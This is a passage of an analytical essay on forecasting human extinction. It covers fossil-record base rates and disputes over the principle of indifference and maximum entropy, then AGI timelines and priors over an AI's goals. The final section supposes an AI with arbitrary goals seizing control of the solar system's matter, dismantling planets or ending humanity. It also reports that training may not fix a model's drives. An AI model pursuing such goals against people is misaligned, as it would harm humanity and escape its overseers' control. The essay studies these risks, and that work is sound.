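| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

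These figures measure how well each rate fits the record. To turn them into probabilities for the rate, we need a prior. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000, and the chance of natural extinction next year is 1 in 200,000. Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same chance for next year if we treat each year as a draw from the urn. Other priors would give different answers.

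Survivorship bias is an obvious worry. If a species needs a long time to develop science, every species that does so will find a long record of survival behind it, even if most species go extinct early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test four models of how long it takes early humans to become able to study their own past. In the simplest, this ability appears by chance, at a constant rate. Even if the ability usually takes vastly longer than 200,000 years to appear, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, with 1 in 14,000 becoming about 1 in 12,000.

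The bias is small because, if the extinction rate were high, the species that survived to study their own past would mostly have short histories. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and takes a million years on average to develop science. Almost all the species that ever study their past will then be the few that happened to develop science very early, and they will find about 1,000 years of history behind them, not 200,000.

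The other models allow more bias. In two of them, the ability becomes more likely over time or requires several steps in a row, and the bias can be severe if an early start is almost impossible. In the fourth, the ability takes a fixed time to develop. If that time were 200,000 years, our record would be no evidence about the extinction rate, because nobody could observe a shorter record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such rigid timing implausible. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, a species would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that much luck should also allow for a lucky early start. They also note that modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing seems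 to have varied a lot.

Other evidence, less exposed to this bias, is consistent with the limits. The highest of several estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, more frequently than the middle limit in the table. But humans survived the most severe one of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

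A forecast of persistence therefore has good support for natural causes. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.1% over a century, and a risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 0.7%.

The limits don't cover new risks created by humans, because the calculation assumes that the danger has stayed constant or fallen throughout the record. Our ancestors survived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about how dangerous those weapons are. The relevant record for nuclear weapons is only about 80 years long. A yearly extinction risk of nearly 3% would still have left a 1 in 10 chance of surviving those years, and only a yearly risk above about 16% would have made the chance of survival less than one in a million.

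People can also make natural dangers worse, for example by spreading a disease through air travel. The record still helps a little. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have raised it at least 14-fold.

They think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, though they admit this is much more speculative. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate they consider compatible with the record. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and human extinction would be hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe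 would have to kill nearly everyone in the wide range of environments where people live, but also predicts that new technology will make more destructive weapons possible.

A technology that doesn't exist yet has no track record, so t = 0 and e^(−μt) equals 1 for every value of μ. Our survival so far is therefore no evidence about whether the technology will be harmless or deadly.

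## Counting survivors instead of atoms

A forecaster with no track record to go on may assign equal probabilities to the alternatives, but the forecast then depends on which alternatives they choose. One commenter on *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, wrote that we can't predict what happens once AI transforms the world, so survival shouldn't be a "privileged hypothesis" and 50/50 is a sensible estimate. Another replied that we could just as well refuse to privilege any particular number of survivors. If every number from zero up to the population of an intergalactic civilisation is equally likely, the chance of extinction is almost zero. Or we could give each individual a 50% chance of surviving, in which case roughly half of humanity lives and extinction is again practically impossible. The second commenter added, "This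 is not a good argument", but could see no obvious difference in structure between it and the argument for 50/50.

Suppose that at most 10 billion people could be alive afterwards. If every number of survivors from zero to 10 billion is equally likely, the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000,000,001. If instead each of 8 billion people independently has an even chance of surviving, the chance that they all die is about 1 in 10^(2.4 × 10^9). This second assumption gives every possible list of survivors the same probability.

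| Alternatives with equal probability | How many there are | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| "Extinct" and "not extinct" | 2 | 1/2 |
| Numbers of survivors from 0 to 10 billion | 10,000,000,001 | about 10^−10 |
| Lists of survivors among 8 billion people | 2^(8 billion) | 2^(−8 billion) |
| Configurations of the solar system | far more | almost 1 |

The answers differ because each list divides the outcomes differently. Counting survivors splits "not extinct" into 10 billion alternatives and leaves "extinct" as one. Naming the survivors splits "not extinct" much further but still leaves "extinct" as one. Listing configurations of matter splits both outcomes, but vastly more arrangements lack people than contain them. None of this extra detail is about what might kill people or keep them alive.

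Each prior also implies forecasts that its holder may not have noticed. If each person's survival is a coin toss, the number of survivors is practically certain to be within 250,000 of 4 billion, which is a remarkably exact forecast for a prior meant to express ignorance. If every number of survivors up to 10 billion is equally likely, the chance of extinction looks negligible, but there is an 8% chance that fewer than 800 million people remain.

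The commenter who had suggested 50/50 conceded that the prior matters, but argued that an AI that kills half of humanity doesn't make much sense, because "major forces have major consequences" and whole species have died out before. The commenter also said that a calamity might leave pockets of survivors. These are better reasons than any in the table because they consider what would cause the deaths. Coin tosses treat each person's survival as independent, but a pandemic or a hostile machine that reaches one person will probably reach others too. Even a loose link between people's fates changes the answer enormously. If all 8 billion people share a single unknown chance of survival, and every value of that chance is equally likely, then every number of survivors is equally likely, as with the balls in the urn. The chance of extinction rises from 1 in 10^(2.4 × 10^9) to about 1 in 8 billion.

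### Cubes and chords

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, illustrates the general problem with the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2. But these same cubes have faces with an area of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. Their volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8.

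A common response is that the problem is badly posed until someone specifies which quantity is evenly distributed. Van Fraassen replies that this abandons the principle of indifference, which was meant to supply probabilities when information is missing. Someone who already knows which quantity is evenly distributed doesn't need the principle.

One repair is to give every doubling in size the same probability. Length, area and volume then give the same probabilities. A range that covers one doubling of the edge covers two doublings of the area and three of the volume, but the full range grows by the same factors, so each range keeps its share of the total. This requires a smallest cube, because there are infinitely many halvings between 2 centimetres and zero. The repair doesn't work for extinction, because no number of halvings takes a population to exactly zero.

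Joseph Bertrand published a geometric version of the problem in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the rim, and then draw a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Here are three ways to get an answer:

- The chord is longer if its distance from the centre is less than half the radius. If all distances are equally likely, the chance is 1/2.
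- Fix one end of the chord. The chord is longer if the other end lies in the middle third of the rim, measured from the fixed end. If all points on the rim are equally likely, the chance is 1/3.
- The chord is longer if its midpoint lies in an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. If all midpoints are equally likely, the chance is 1/4.

Jaynes argued that the wording does settle the answer. Since the problem doesn't give the circle's exact size or position, making the circle slightly larger or moving it slightly to the left shouldn't change the answer, and only 1/2 meets this requirement. This is convincing for long straws thrown from a distance by someone who can't aim, but not for someone who picks two points on the rim with a spinner, which gives 1/3. Van Fraassen notes that Jaynes has to assume the problem mentions every relevant factor, which may be false.

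How the possibilities are divided can also change what a person should do. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) discusses a choice between two options with two possible states of the world. The first option is worth 8 in state A and 2 in state B, and the second is worth 1 in state A and 7 in state B. If the states are equally probable, the options average 5 and 4, so the first is better. Suppose state B is then split into two duplicates, according to whether a coin in another town lands heads or tails, and all three states are given equal probability. The averages become 4 and 5, so the second option is better, although nothing relevant has changed.

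### Which alternatives are basic?

Keynes meant to prevent these contradictions by banning equal probabilities for alternatives that we know how to split. Norton recounts one of Keynes's examples, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If the three are equally likely, France gets 1/3, but if we merge the other two into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2. The ban rules out the merged version because we know how to split the British Isles into Ireland and Great Britain.

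Keynes's rule rules out "extinct or not", because "not extinct" splits into numbers of survivors. It also excludes the numbers, because 4 billion survivors could be any of a huge number of different groups of people. Each list of survivors then splits into configurations, so the rule seems to favour configurations, although these also split if we specify positions more finely. But Keynes wanted the parts to be of the same kind as the whole, and "this atom is here" is arguably not the same kind of statement as "this person survives". On that reading, the lists of survivors can't be divided further, and the chance of extinction is 2^(−8 billion). The rule can therefore support either the most confident forecast of survival in the table or the most confident forecast of extinction.

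Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes a different test: give equal probabilities to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier events than later ones, and parts than the wholes they make up. In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The chance that the lamp is on should be 1/3, not 1/2, because the marble's color determines whether the lamp is on.

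Huemer also imagines an artificial brain that could be in any of 4 million physical states, 100,000 of them painful and 50,000 pleasant. If pain, pleasure and neither are equally likely, the chance of pain is 1/3. Huemer instead treats the physical states as equally likely, because they determine what the brain feels, and calculates a 2.5% chance of pain.

This example is close to Yudkowsky's remark. Whether humans are alive depends on how matter is arranged, just as pain depends on the state of the brain, so configurations rank above every other row in the table under Huemer's test. But the test also ranks causes above their effects. The configuration of the solar system in 2100 will result from earlier configurations, so we should spread probability over the earlier ones and use the laws of motion to work out the later ones.

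If we move the even spread back in time, it stays even by Liouville's theorem and gives the same result for 2100. The forecast changes only when we use evidence to discard the configurations that don't fit the solar system we see today, as in the two-step method for the nitrogen.

Huemer's test doesn't always give a clear ranking. Suppose Sue drove 100 miles in somewhere between one and two hours, and we want the chance that it took her at most an hour and a half. Treating all durations as equally likely gives 1/2, while treating all average speeds as equally likely gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3, because Sue's speed caused the trip to take as long as it did. But if she adjusted her speed to arrive on time for an appointment, her intended duration determined her speed. Likewise, the basic quantity in the cube factory depends on whether a machine cuts each cube to a chosen length or a worker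 pours a chosen volume of iron into a mould. We need to know something about the process to tell which quantity is basic.

The result of Huemer's test also depends on how we understand laws of nature. Huemer thinks that laws govern events, so the chance of an outcome is more basic than the outcome. Treating every possible chance as equally probable then leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which allows learning from experience. On the rival view, laws only summarise what happens, so individual events are more basic and the test leads back to treating every history as equally likely. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the rival view, but someone who already holds it could just as well reject the test.

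The test can also give odd results when the basic alternatives include strict laws. Huemer tries giving half the probability to the hypothesis that a process always has the same result and half to the hypothesis that it has some fixed chance of each of two results. After one trial, the probability of the same result next time is 83%, which Huemer calls "scarcely believable". He suggests ways to lower it, all of which involve adding alternatives.

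### Is the principle to blame?

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White argued that these puzzles do not refute the principle of indifference. The principle requires only that we give two statements the same probability if our evidence supports them equally. To get a contradiction, we also have to claim that our evidence supports certain statements equally, and White thinks the mistake is in those claims.

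His argument carries over to survivors. Suppose our evidence supports "no survivors" and "at least one survivor" equally, and also supports "no survivors" and "exactly one survivor" equally. Then it must support "exactly one survivor" and "at least one survivor" equally. That is absurd, because we have no reason to rule out two survivors, or two billion. We reached this absurdity without using probability or the principle of indifference, so at least one of the claims about evidence must be false.

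This is a good defence, but it makes the principle much less useful. White doesn't tell us which of the two claims is false, and we would need to know that for the table. A person who says "I have no reason to prefer any of these" may be wrong. Swanson describes a related limitation, which is that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous way to express equal ignorance about two possibilities, so the principle remains a rule of thumb there. He builds a larger system of logic in which the principle can be stated exactly.

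Richard Pettigrew's 2016 defence is based on accuracy. Suppose you give extinction a probability of p, and your penalty is the square of the difference between p and the truth, which counts as 1 if extinction happens and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 if humanity survives but 0.81 if it doesn't. With p = 0.5, it is 0.25 either way. Anyone who wants to minimise the worst possible penalty should therefore choose 0.5. For a longer list of possibilities, the same attitude to risk leads to equal probabilities for every item. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, gives a related argument based on minimising the worst expected loss.

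Such arguments explain why a cautious person would spread probability evenly over a list of possibilities, but they don't determine which list to use. If the list is just extinction and survival, extinction gets a probability of 1/2. If it is the possible numbers of survivors, extinction gets 10^−10, and if it is the configurations of the solar system, extinction gets almost 1. It is also debatable whether someone forming beliefs should care only about the worst case.

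Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the probabilities Pettigrew recommends make it impossible to learn from experience. Treating every list of survivors as equally likely has this fault, as did treating every sequence of balls from the urn that way. Each of the 8 billion people would still have a 50% chance of survival even if we learned of the deaths of all the others.

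### Ignorance that stays the same

Norton's conclusion is the opposite of White's. He accepts that we should treat alternatives alike when nothing favours one of them, and that describing them differently shouldn't change our beliefs. But he rejects the assumption that a probability distribution can represent complete ignorance.

He looks for examples in which neither description could be better. One is a glass of water and wine in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. If all ratios of water to wine are equally likely, the chance that the glass holds more water than wine is 2/3. If all ratios of wine to water are equally likely, that chance is 1/3. Any reason for choosing one ratio would be as good a reason for choosing the other, since the two descriptions differ only in which liquid has which name.

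An uneven distribution can solve this particular problem by giving each liquid a 50% chance of being the larger part. But greater ignorance brings more symmetries, and Norton shows that they soon conflict. Suppose we know only that a number x lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it instead by 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. If our beliefs about both are the same, x is as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8. We could also describe it by 1 − √(2x − x²). This also lies between 0 and 1, and applying the formula twice gives back x. The formula turns 0.2 into 0.4 and reverses the order of the numbers, so x must be as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4. Both conditions hold only if x has no chance of being between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from other numbers rules out the rest of the range in the same way, so no distribution satisfies both symmetries.

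Norton's own proposal has only three degrees of belief: one for statements that must be true, one for statements that can't be, and a single "ignorance" value for all the rest. He illustrates it with a coded message about two events, "land" and "sea". Two code books list the same 16 possible messages, but each code number stands for opposite messages in the two books. Someone in complete ignorance shouldn't care which book is in use, so "land" and "not land" get the same degree of belief. Since a statement can't have less support than another statement that implies it, "land and sea" and "land or sea" get that degree too.

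For the four priors, this means that "extinct", "not extinct" and "exactly one survivor" all have the same standing. White thinks nobody's evidence could give them the same standing, while Norton thinks complete ignorance does. They may both be right, because hardly anyone is completely ignorant about the survival of humanity. A person who considers "at least one survivor" more credible than "exactly 4,000,000,001 survivors" is not completely ignorant in Norton's sense. Such ignorance also gives no odds, so it can't justify any of the figures in the table, including 1/2. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, accepts similar requirements but meets them with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

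### Is the finest description the right one?

A coarse list of alternatives, such as "win or lose" for a lottery, can hide the fact that one could come about in many more ways than another. Treating every detailed configuration as equally likely at least avoids that mistake.

But the answers don't settle down as we add detail, as we would expect if more detail brought us closer to the right one. Going from "extinct or not" to the number of survivors, then to their names, and then to atoms changes the chance of extinction from 1/2 to 10^−10, then to 2^(−8 billion), and then to almost 1. We could add still more detail by listing whole histories of configurations, but treating all of those as equally likely makes learning impossible.

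Spreading probability evenly over fine alternatives works when some process treats them alike. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines will cross one. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and all angles and distances from the nearest line are equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. Experiments have agreed well with this, although van Fraassen mentions doubts about how carefully they were done. The calculation works because a casual toss doesn't favour any angle or position, and it would fail if someone laid the needles down by hand. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, similarly holds that when a physical process settles an outcome, our probabilities should reflect the relevant features of that process as far as possible. She denies that indifference is a rule of reason that holds before any experience.

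Treating every arrangement of atoms as equally likely is therefore a good choice for a gas that has had time to mix, but a poor one for the solar system in 2100. Treating every possible list of survivors as equally likely would be a good choice if somebody tossed a coin for each person.

Daniel Bernoulli applied an even spread of probability to the solar system in the 1730s, in an essay that shared a prize from the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He wanted to know why the six known planets all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the Sun's equator. If every tilt from 0 to 90 degrees were equally likely for each planet, the chance of this would be (1/12)^6, or about 3 in 10 million. Van Fraassen points out that equal probability in such calculations can mean either that we know of no cause or that there is no cause. Bernoulli took it as the hypothesis that the orbits arose by chance, and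 he rejected it because it made the observed orbits so unlikely.

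## The year a technology arrives: maximum entropy needs a base measure

People also spread probability over years, and a wide spread often passes for modesty. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues with several imaginary opponents about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. One of them, Chris Humbali, advocates intellectual humility and keeps asking, "What if you're wrong?"

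### Humbali's argument

The main target of the dialogue is a 2020 report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. Its median date for AGI was 2050, with wide margins on both sides. Yudkowsky avoids naming a year, but admits that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050.

Humbali argues that Yudkowsky's distribution has lower entropy because it puts more probability on each year before 2050. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky is wrong, "it should shift your probability distributions in the direction of maximum entropy", and so towards the later date.

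Yudkowsky replies that this proves too much. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a forecaster who knew nothing else might expect it to take about 50,000 more. Humbali agrees that this forecast has higher entropy and calls it too unconfident. But when Yudkowsky describes someone who is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years, Humbali calls that person overconfident.

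A forecast can be extremely spread out and still imply near certainty that nobody now living will see AGI. Spreading the probability evenly over the next 100,000 years gives a median of 50,000 years and puts only 1% in the first thousand. Counted over years, this forecast has 16.6 bits of entropy, compared with 6.6 for an even spread over one century.

Humbali retreats to a distribution over the next century with a median of 30 years, calls this "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be", and says everyone else should treat it as a base rate and move towards it whenever they doubt their own views. But the 30-year median is suspiciously familiar. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* cites a law attributed to Charles Platt that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast, as the 2020 report did.

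Uncertainty can still shift a forecast in one direction if there is a specific reason for the shift. Yudkowsky thinks people will keep finding more efficient ways to build AI, so an estimate based on today's methods is probably too late. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy objects that today's methods might not lead to AGI at all, in which case the estimate could just as well be too early. Yudkowsky concedes there is "some justice" in this and falls back on arguing that we can learn very little from the estimate.

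Yudkowsky's use of maximum entropy in 2023 is consistent with this if the molecules were only an illustration. In both conversations, somebody treats being unsure as a safe position, and he answers that being unsure over a different space gives an extreme forecast. But if he meant that people who are unsure should move towards predicting extinction, he would be repeating Humbali's mistake by choosing a space himself, with atoms in place of years, and telling everyone else to fall back on it.

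He was also more willing to draw a conclusion from ignorance in 2023 than in 2021, though he had a reason. According to the dialogue, a few things are predictable even when most of the details are not. He includes "AGI eventually" among them, without a date. In 2023 he also included human extinction, which needs a separate argument.

### Entropy relative to what?

Yudkowsky attacks Humbali's conclusion but never says what is wrong with the mathematics. A commenter who writes as davidad did. Entropy doesn't belong to a distribution alone, because it depends on a base measure, and Humbali had chosen one without noticing. For a finite list of outcomes, the full formula is

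H_μ(p) = −Σ p log(p/μ) = −D_KL(p‖μ).

Here p is the probability of an outcome, μ is the weight the base measure gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p departs from μ. If the weights add up to 1, the divergence is zero when p equals μ and positive otherwise. The entropy is therefore highest, at zero, when p = μ, so maximising it with no other information gives back the base measure.

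Suppose a technology will arrive in the next hundred years, and we divide the century into years 1 to 10, 11 to 50 and 51 to 100. One base measure gives each period a weight of 1/3. Another weights the periods by length, which gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Probabilities of the three periods | Entropy in bits, periods weighted equally | Entropy in bits, years weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −0.30 |
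| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.77 |

The forecast in the last row, which favours an early arrival, has higher entropy than the middle one if we weight periods equally and much lower entropy if we weight years equally. So there is no answer to which of the two is humbler until somebody picks a base measure. (The entropy formula for dice and coins gives every outcome a weight of 1, which adds 1.58 bits to each number in the middle column and leaves their order unchanged.)

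The maximum-entropy forecast departs from the base measure only as much as new information requires. If we learn that the first period has a probability of 30%, the forecast splits the other 70% between the other two periods in proportion to their base-measure weights. That gives 35% each if the periods are weighted equally, or about 31% and 39% if the years are. If we learn instead that the technology won't arrive in the first ten years, the same rule rescales the probabilities of the other two periods to total 100%, which is ordinary conditioning.

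According to davidad, Humbali twice confuses a base measure with a prior. Humbali first counts every year equally, as if that were neutral, and uses the result to criticise Yudkowsky. When this leads to the absurd median of 50,000 years, Humbali adopts Humbali's own forecast as the new base measure, so every other forecast has lower entropy by definition. A group could coherently agree to measure its members' confidence by their distance from its median view, davidad adds, and require them to back any departure with bets. But the group would need some other reason to think its median was a good forecast.

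### Ten years out of a hundred

If all of the next 100 years are equally likely, the technology has a 10% chance of arriving in the first decade. If we instead spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait, from 1 year to 100, then 1 to 10 years and 10 to 100 years each cover one tenfold increase, and the chance is 50%. The latest possible date matters as well:

| Latest possible arrival | Chance within 10 years, even over years | Chance within 10 years, even over the logarithm |
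|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 33% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 25% |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 17% |

With no latest date, both columns fall to zero and neither even spread exists. A prior is called improper if its total weight is infinite, so that no rescaling makes it add up to 1. Maximum entropy can't pick a distribution here, because spreading the probability over twice as many years always adds another bit of entropy. The spread that is even in the logarithm also needs a shortest wait. With a limit of 100 years, lowering the shortest wait from a year to a second raises the chance of arrival within ten years from 50% to 89%.

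One could impose an enormous limit and hope that the exact number doesn't matter. For example, davidad uses 1.8 × 10^308, roughly the largest number that computers can store in a standard 64-bit format. If that is the limit in years, the chance of arrival in the next millennium is about 6 × 10^−306.

Years also lack the symmetry that justifies equal probabilities for a shuffled deck. Reversing the order of the years would change the forecaster's problem, because what engineers can build in 2060 depends on what they have built by 2059.

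### Jaynes's remedy

Jaynes (1968) had met the same difficulty in *Prior Probabilities*. If we extend Shannon's entropy to continuous quantities in the obvious way, the results depend on how we describe the quantity, so he measured entropy relative to a base measure. That measure is also the prior of someone with no other information, so choosing it is the old problem of how to describe complete ignorance.

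Jaynes's remedy, which he also applied to Bertrand's chord problem, is to look for changes that leave the problem unchanged. Two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, so these changes must not affect the prior. Jaynes calls this indifference between problems, as opposed to indifference between events.

In one of his examples, events happen at random at an unknown average rate λ. Two observers time them with clocks that run at different speeds, so one observer's rate is q times the other's.

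1. They are watching the same events, so their priors must agree once we convert the units. If f is the density of the first observer's prior and g the density of the second's, then f(λ) = q g(qλ).
2. Neither knows anything about the time scale, so they have the same information and must use the same function. That makes f and g equal.
3. So f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q, which holds only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ.

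This prior gives equal weight to every doubling of the rate. If we average over all rates, the wait t for the next event has a density proportional to 1/t, which is the even spread over the logarithm of t. A forecaster who knew nothing about the time scale would therefore have a reason to choose the 50% in the first row of the table over the 10%.

The prior is improper, but the posterior is proper if the event has happened at least once. After n events in a time T, the estimated rate is n/T. AGI hasn't happened yet, so n = 0. The weight then concentrates at rates near zero, and the forecast tends towards "never". Jaynes found the same result for repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, and thought it sensible in some cases. A chemist who sees one sample from an unlabelled jar dissolve in water concludes that the rest will dissolve too, while Laplace's rule gives the next sample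 only a 2/3 chance. But the prior is a bad choice for inventions, which can succeed after many failures, as powered flight did.

The symmetry is also only approximate. Jaynes points out that no earthly problem stays equivalent when it is moved from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula, or enlarged from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy. People who forecast technology know roughly how long it takes to train an engineer or build a factory, so for them forecasting over a week and forecasting over a century are not equivalent problems.

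### When atoms change places

Swapping two identical hydrogen atoms in the solar system is certainly a symmetry of this kind, because it makes no difference to anything. But it leaves every living person alive, so we can't use it to decide how to weigh arrangements with people against arrangements without them.

Making all arrangements equally probable would require a much stronger symmetry, in which moving a city's atoms into empty space near Jupiter leaves the forecaster's problem unchanged. A forecaster who knows physics and history can't accept that. They know where the city is and that chemical bonds and gravity hold it together, and they know of nothing that would scatter it by next year.

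Physics supports part of Yudkowsky's picture, because Liouville's theorem is a good reason to use volume in position and momentum as the base measure for configurations. But a forecast also needs evidence about the present and the laws of motion, as it did for the nitrogen. Jaynes says his own ignorance distributions do "not strictly represent any realistic state of knowledge". Anyone who uses the volume of configurations as a forecast for 2100 makes Humbali's first mistake of treating a base measure as a prior.

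### How a forecaster changes their mind

People revise their timelines in response to evidence, sometimes by a lot. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Patel gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

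AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. After spending three months inside the AI company Anthropic, METR concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI.

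By Humbali's standard, Patel has become less humble, since he now puts more probability on fewer years. But strong evidence should concentrate a forecast in this way. Suppose some evidence is a hundred times more likely if a technology will arrive within ten years than if it won't. A forecaster who started at 10% should move to 92%, and one who started at 50% should move to 99%. The choice of base measure therefore matters much less after the evidence comes in than it did before.

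It is debatable whether mathematics is evidence of that strength. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little sign that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Laboratories want whatever makes their models better, even if nobody understands why it works. This is a good argument for expecting faster AI research, but a weaker one for expecting expert performance in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

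Forecasts based on evidence can also do better than Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests. The dialogue presents the roboticist Hans Moravec as having predicted strong AI for about 2010 by comparing computers with brains. But commenters on Yudkowsky's post found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's 1988 book, which points to 2028. This is only one forecast, but from late 2026 it looks far better than a median of 50,000 years.

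People who have seen the same evidence still disagree. In Patel's (2026) discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both thought that the gap was fairly small and that society needs a plan either way. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, which we can't infer from when the systems arrive.

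## Spreading probability over what an AI might want

How an AI treats people depends partly on its goal. When Patel objected to equal probability for all configurations, Yudkowsky amended his claim to say that an AI was equally likely to maximise any of "all computations that can be run over configurations of solar-system". Such a computation gives each arrangement of matter a score, and the AI's goal is to bring about the arrangement with the highest score.

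Unlike the original claim, the amended one includes a cause for the outcome. Random scattering almost never makes a paperclip, but a machine that wants paperclips and has enough control over matter could make them almost exclusively. The outcome can therefore be both orderly and arbitrary.

### From random goals to random arrangements

On one reading of "equally likely", the amendment changes nothing about the chance of extinction:

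1. There are N configurations. A random goal gives each one a score, and every score is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, such as the numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Two draws from a continuous distribution almost never tie, so one configuration has the highest score.
3. Exchanging the scores of any two configurations leaves all the probabilities as they were. Each configuration therefore has the same chance of coming top, which is 1/N.
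4. An AI that can bring about any configuration brings about the top one. The chance that humans are alive is then the share of configurations that contain living humans, or roughly 1 in 10^(10^29).

This is the swap argument for a shuffled deck, with scores in place of card faces. It also brings back the original problem with paperclips. Nearly all configurations have no pattern, so the highest-scoring one almost certainly has none either. The AI would take the planets apart to put every atom in an exact position in a cloud that looked like any other.

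No real machine could have such a goal. The row of 100 sites with 50 atoms has about 10^29 arrangements, and a table with a one-byte score for each would fill a hundred billion billion gigabytes. A goal that fits inside a machine has to score arrangements by a rule based on features that many arrangements share.

The chance that people survive then depends on which things the AI might value and how value grows with quantity. Suppose an AI with full control of the solar system can turn its matter into 100 kinds of thing, one of which is living people. It gives each kind a weight, drawn uniformly and independently from between −1 and 1. If value grows in proportion to quantity, the AI puts all the matter into the kind with the highest weight, and people survive 1% of the time. If value grows with the square root of quantity, each additional unit of a kind adds less value, so the AI makes some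 of every kind with a positive weight. People then survive half the time.

| Random goals | What the AI does | Chance that people survive |
|---|---|---|
| An independent score for each configuration | Builds one patternless arrangement | about 1 in 10^(10^29) |
| A coin toss labels each configuration good or bad | Leaves nearly everything alone | almost 1 |
| Weights on 100 kinds of thing, value in proportion to quantity | Makes only the top kind | 1% |
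| The same weights, value as the square root of quantity | Makes some of every kind it likes | 50% |

The second row assumes that the AI does no more work than it needs to. The present arrangement has an even chance of being good already. If it isn't, the AI can move one atom and check again, and the chance that a hundred such changes all fail is about 1 in 10^30.

A simplicity prior gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. This makes orderly outcomes much more likely, because "as many paperclips as possible" is far shorter than a list of positions for every atom. Whether the order is likely to include people depends on how long a description "people living well" needs compared with other goals.

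The amendment improves on the original prior in one way, by making the AI's abilities matter. If the AI can bring about only some arrangements, each of those is equally likely to be the one it most prefers. An AI that could bring about a thousand arrangements, 990 of them with people, would leave people alive 99% of the time even with a completely random goal. The original prior gave the same chance of extinction whether or not anyone had built an AI.

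### What we know about training

Patel replied that we know what the loss function and the training data look like. A loss function measures a model's errors, and training adjusts the model to reduce them. He granted that this knowledge doesn't guarantee which drives the model ends up with.

Yudkowsky pointed to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that want many other things. In South Korea today, for example, the average woman has fewer than one child. Patel found the comparison encouraging. He said that if AIs turn out as close to their loss function as people are to theirs, the result might be a very good world. Yudkowsky asked how maximizing text prediction would lead to a good world, and Patel answered that companies also train models on human ratings and may have other methods that work.

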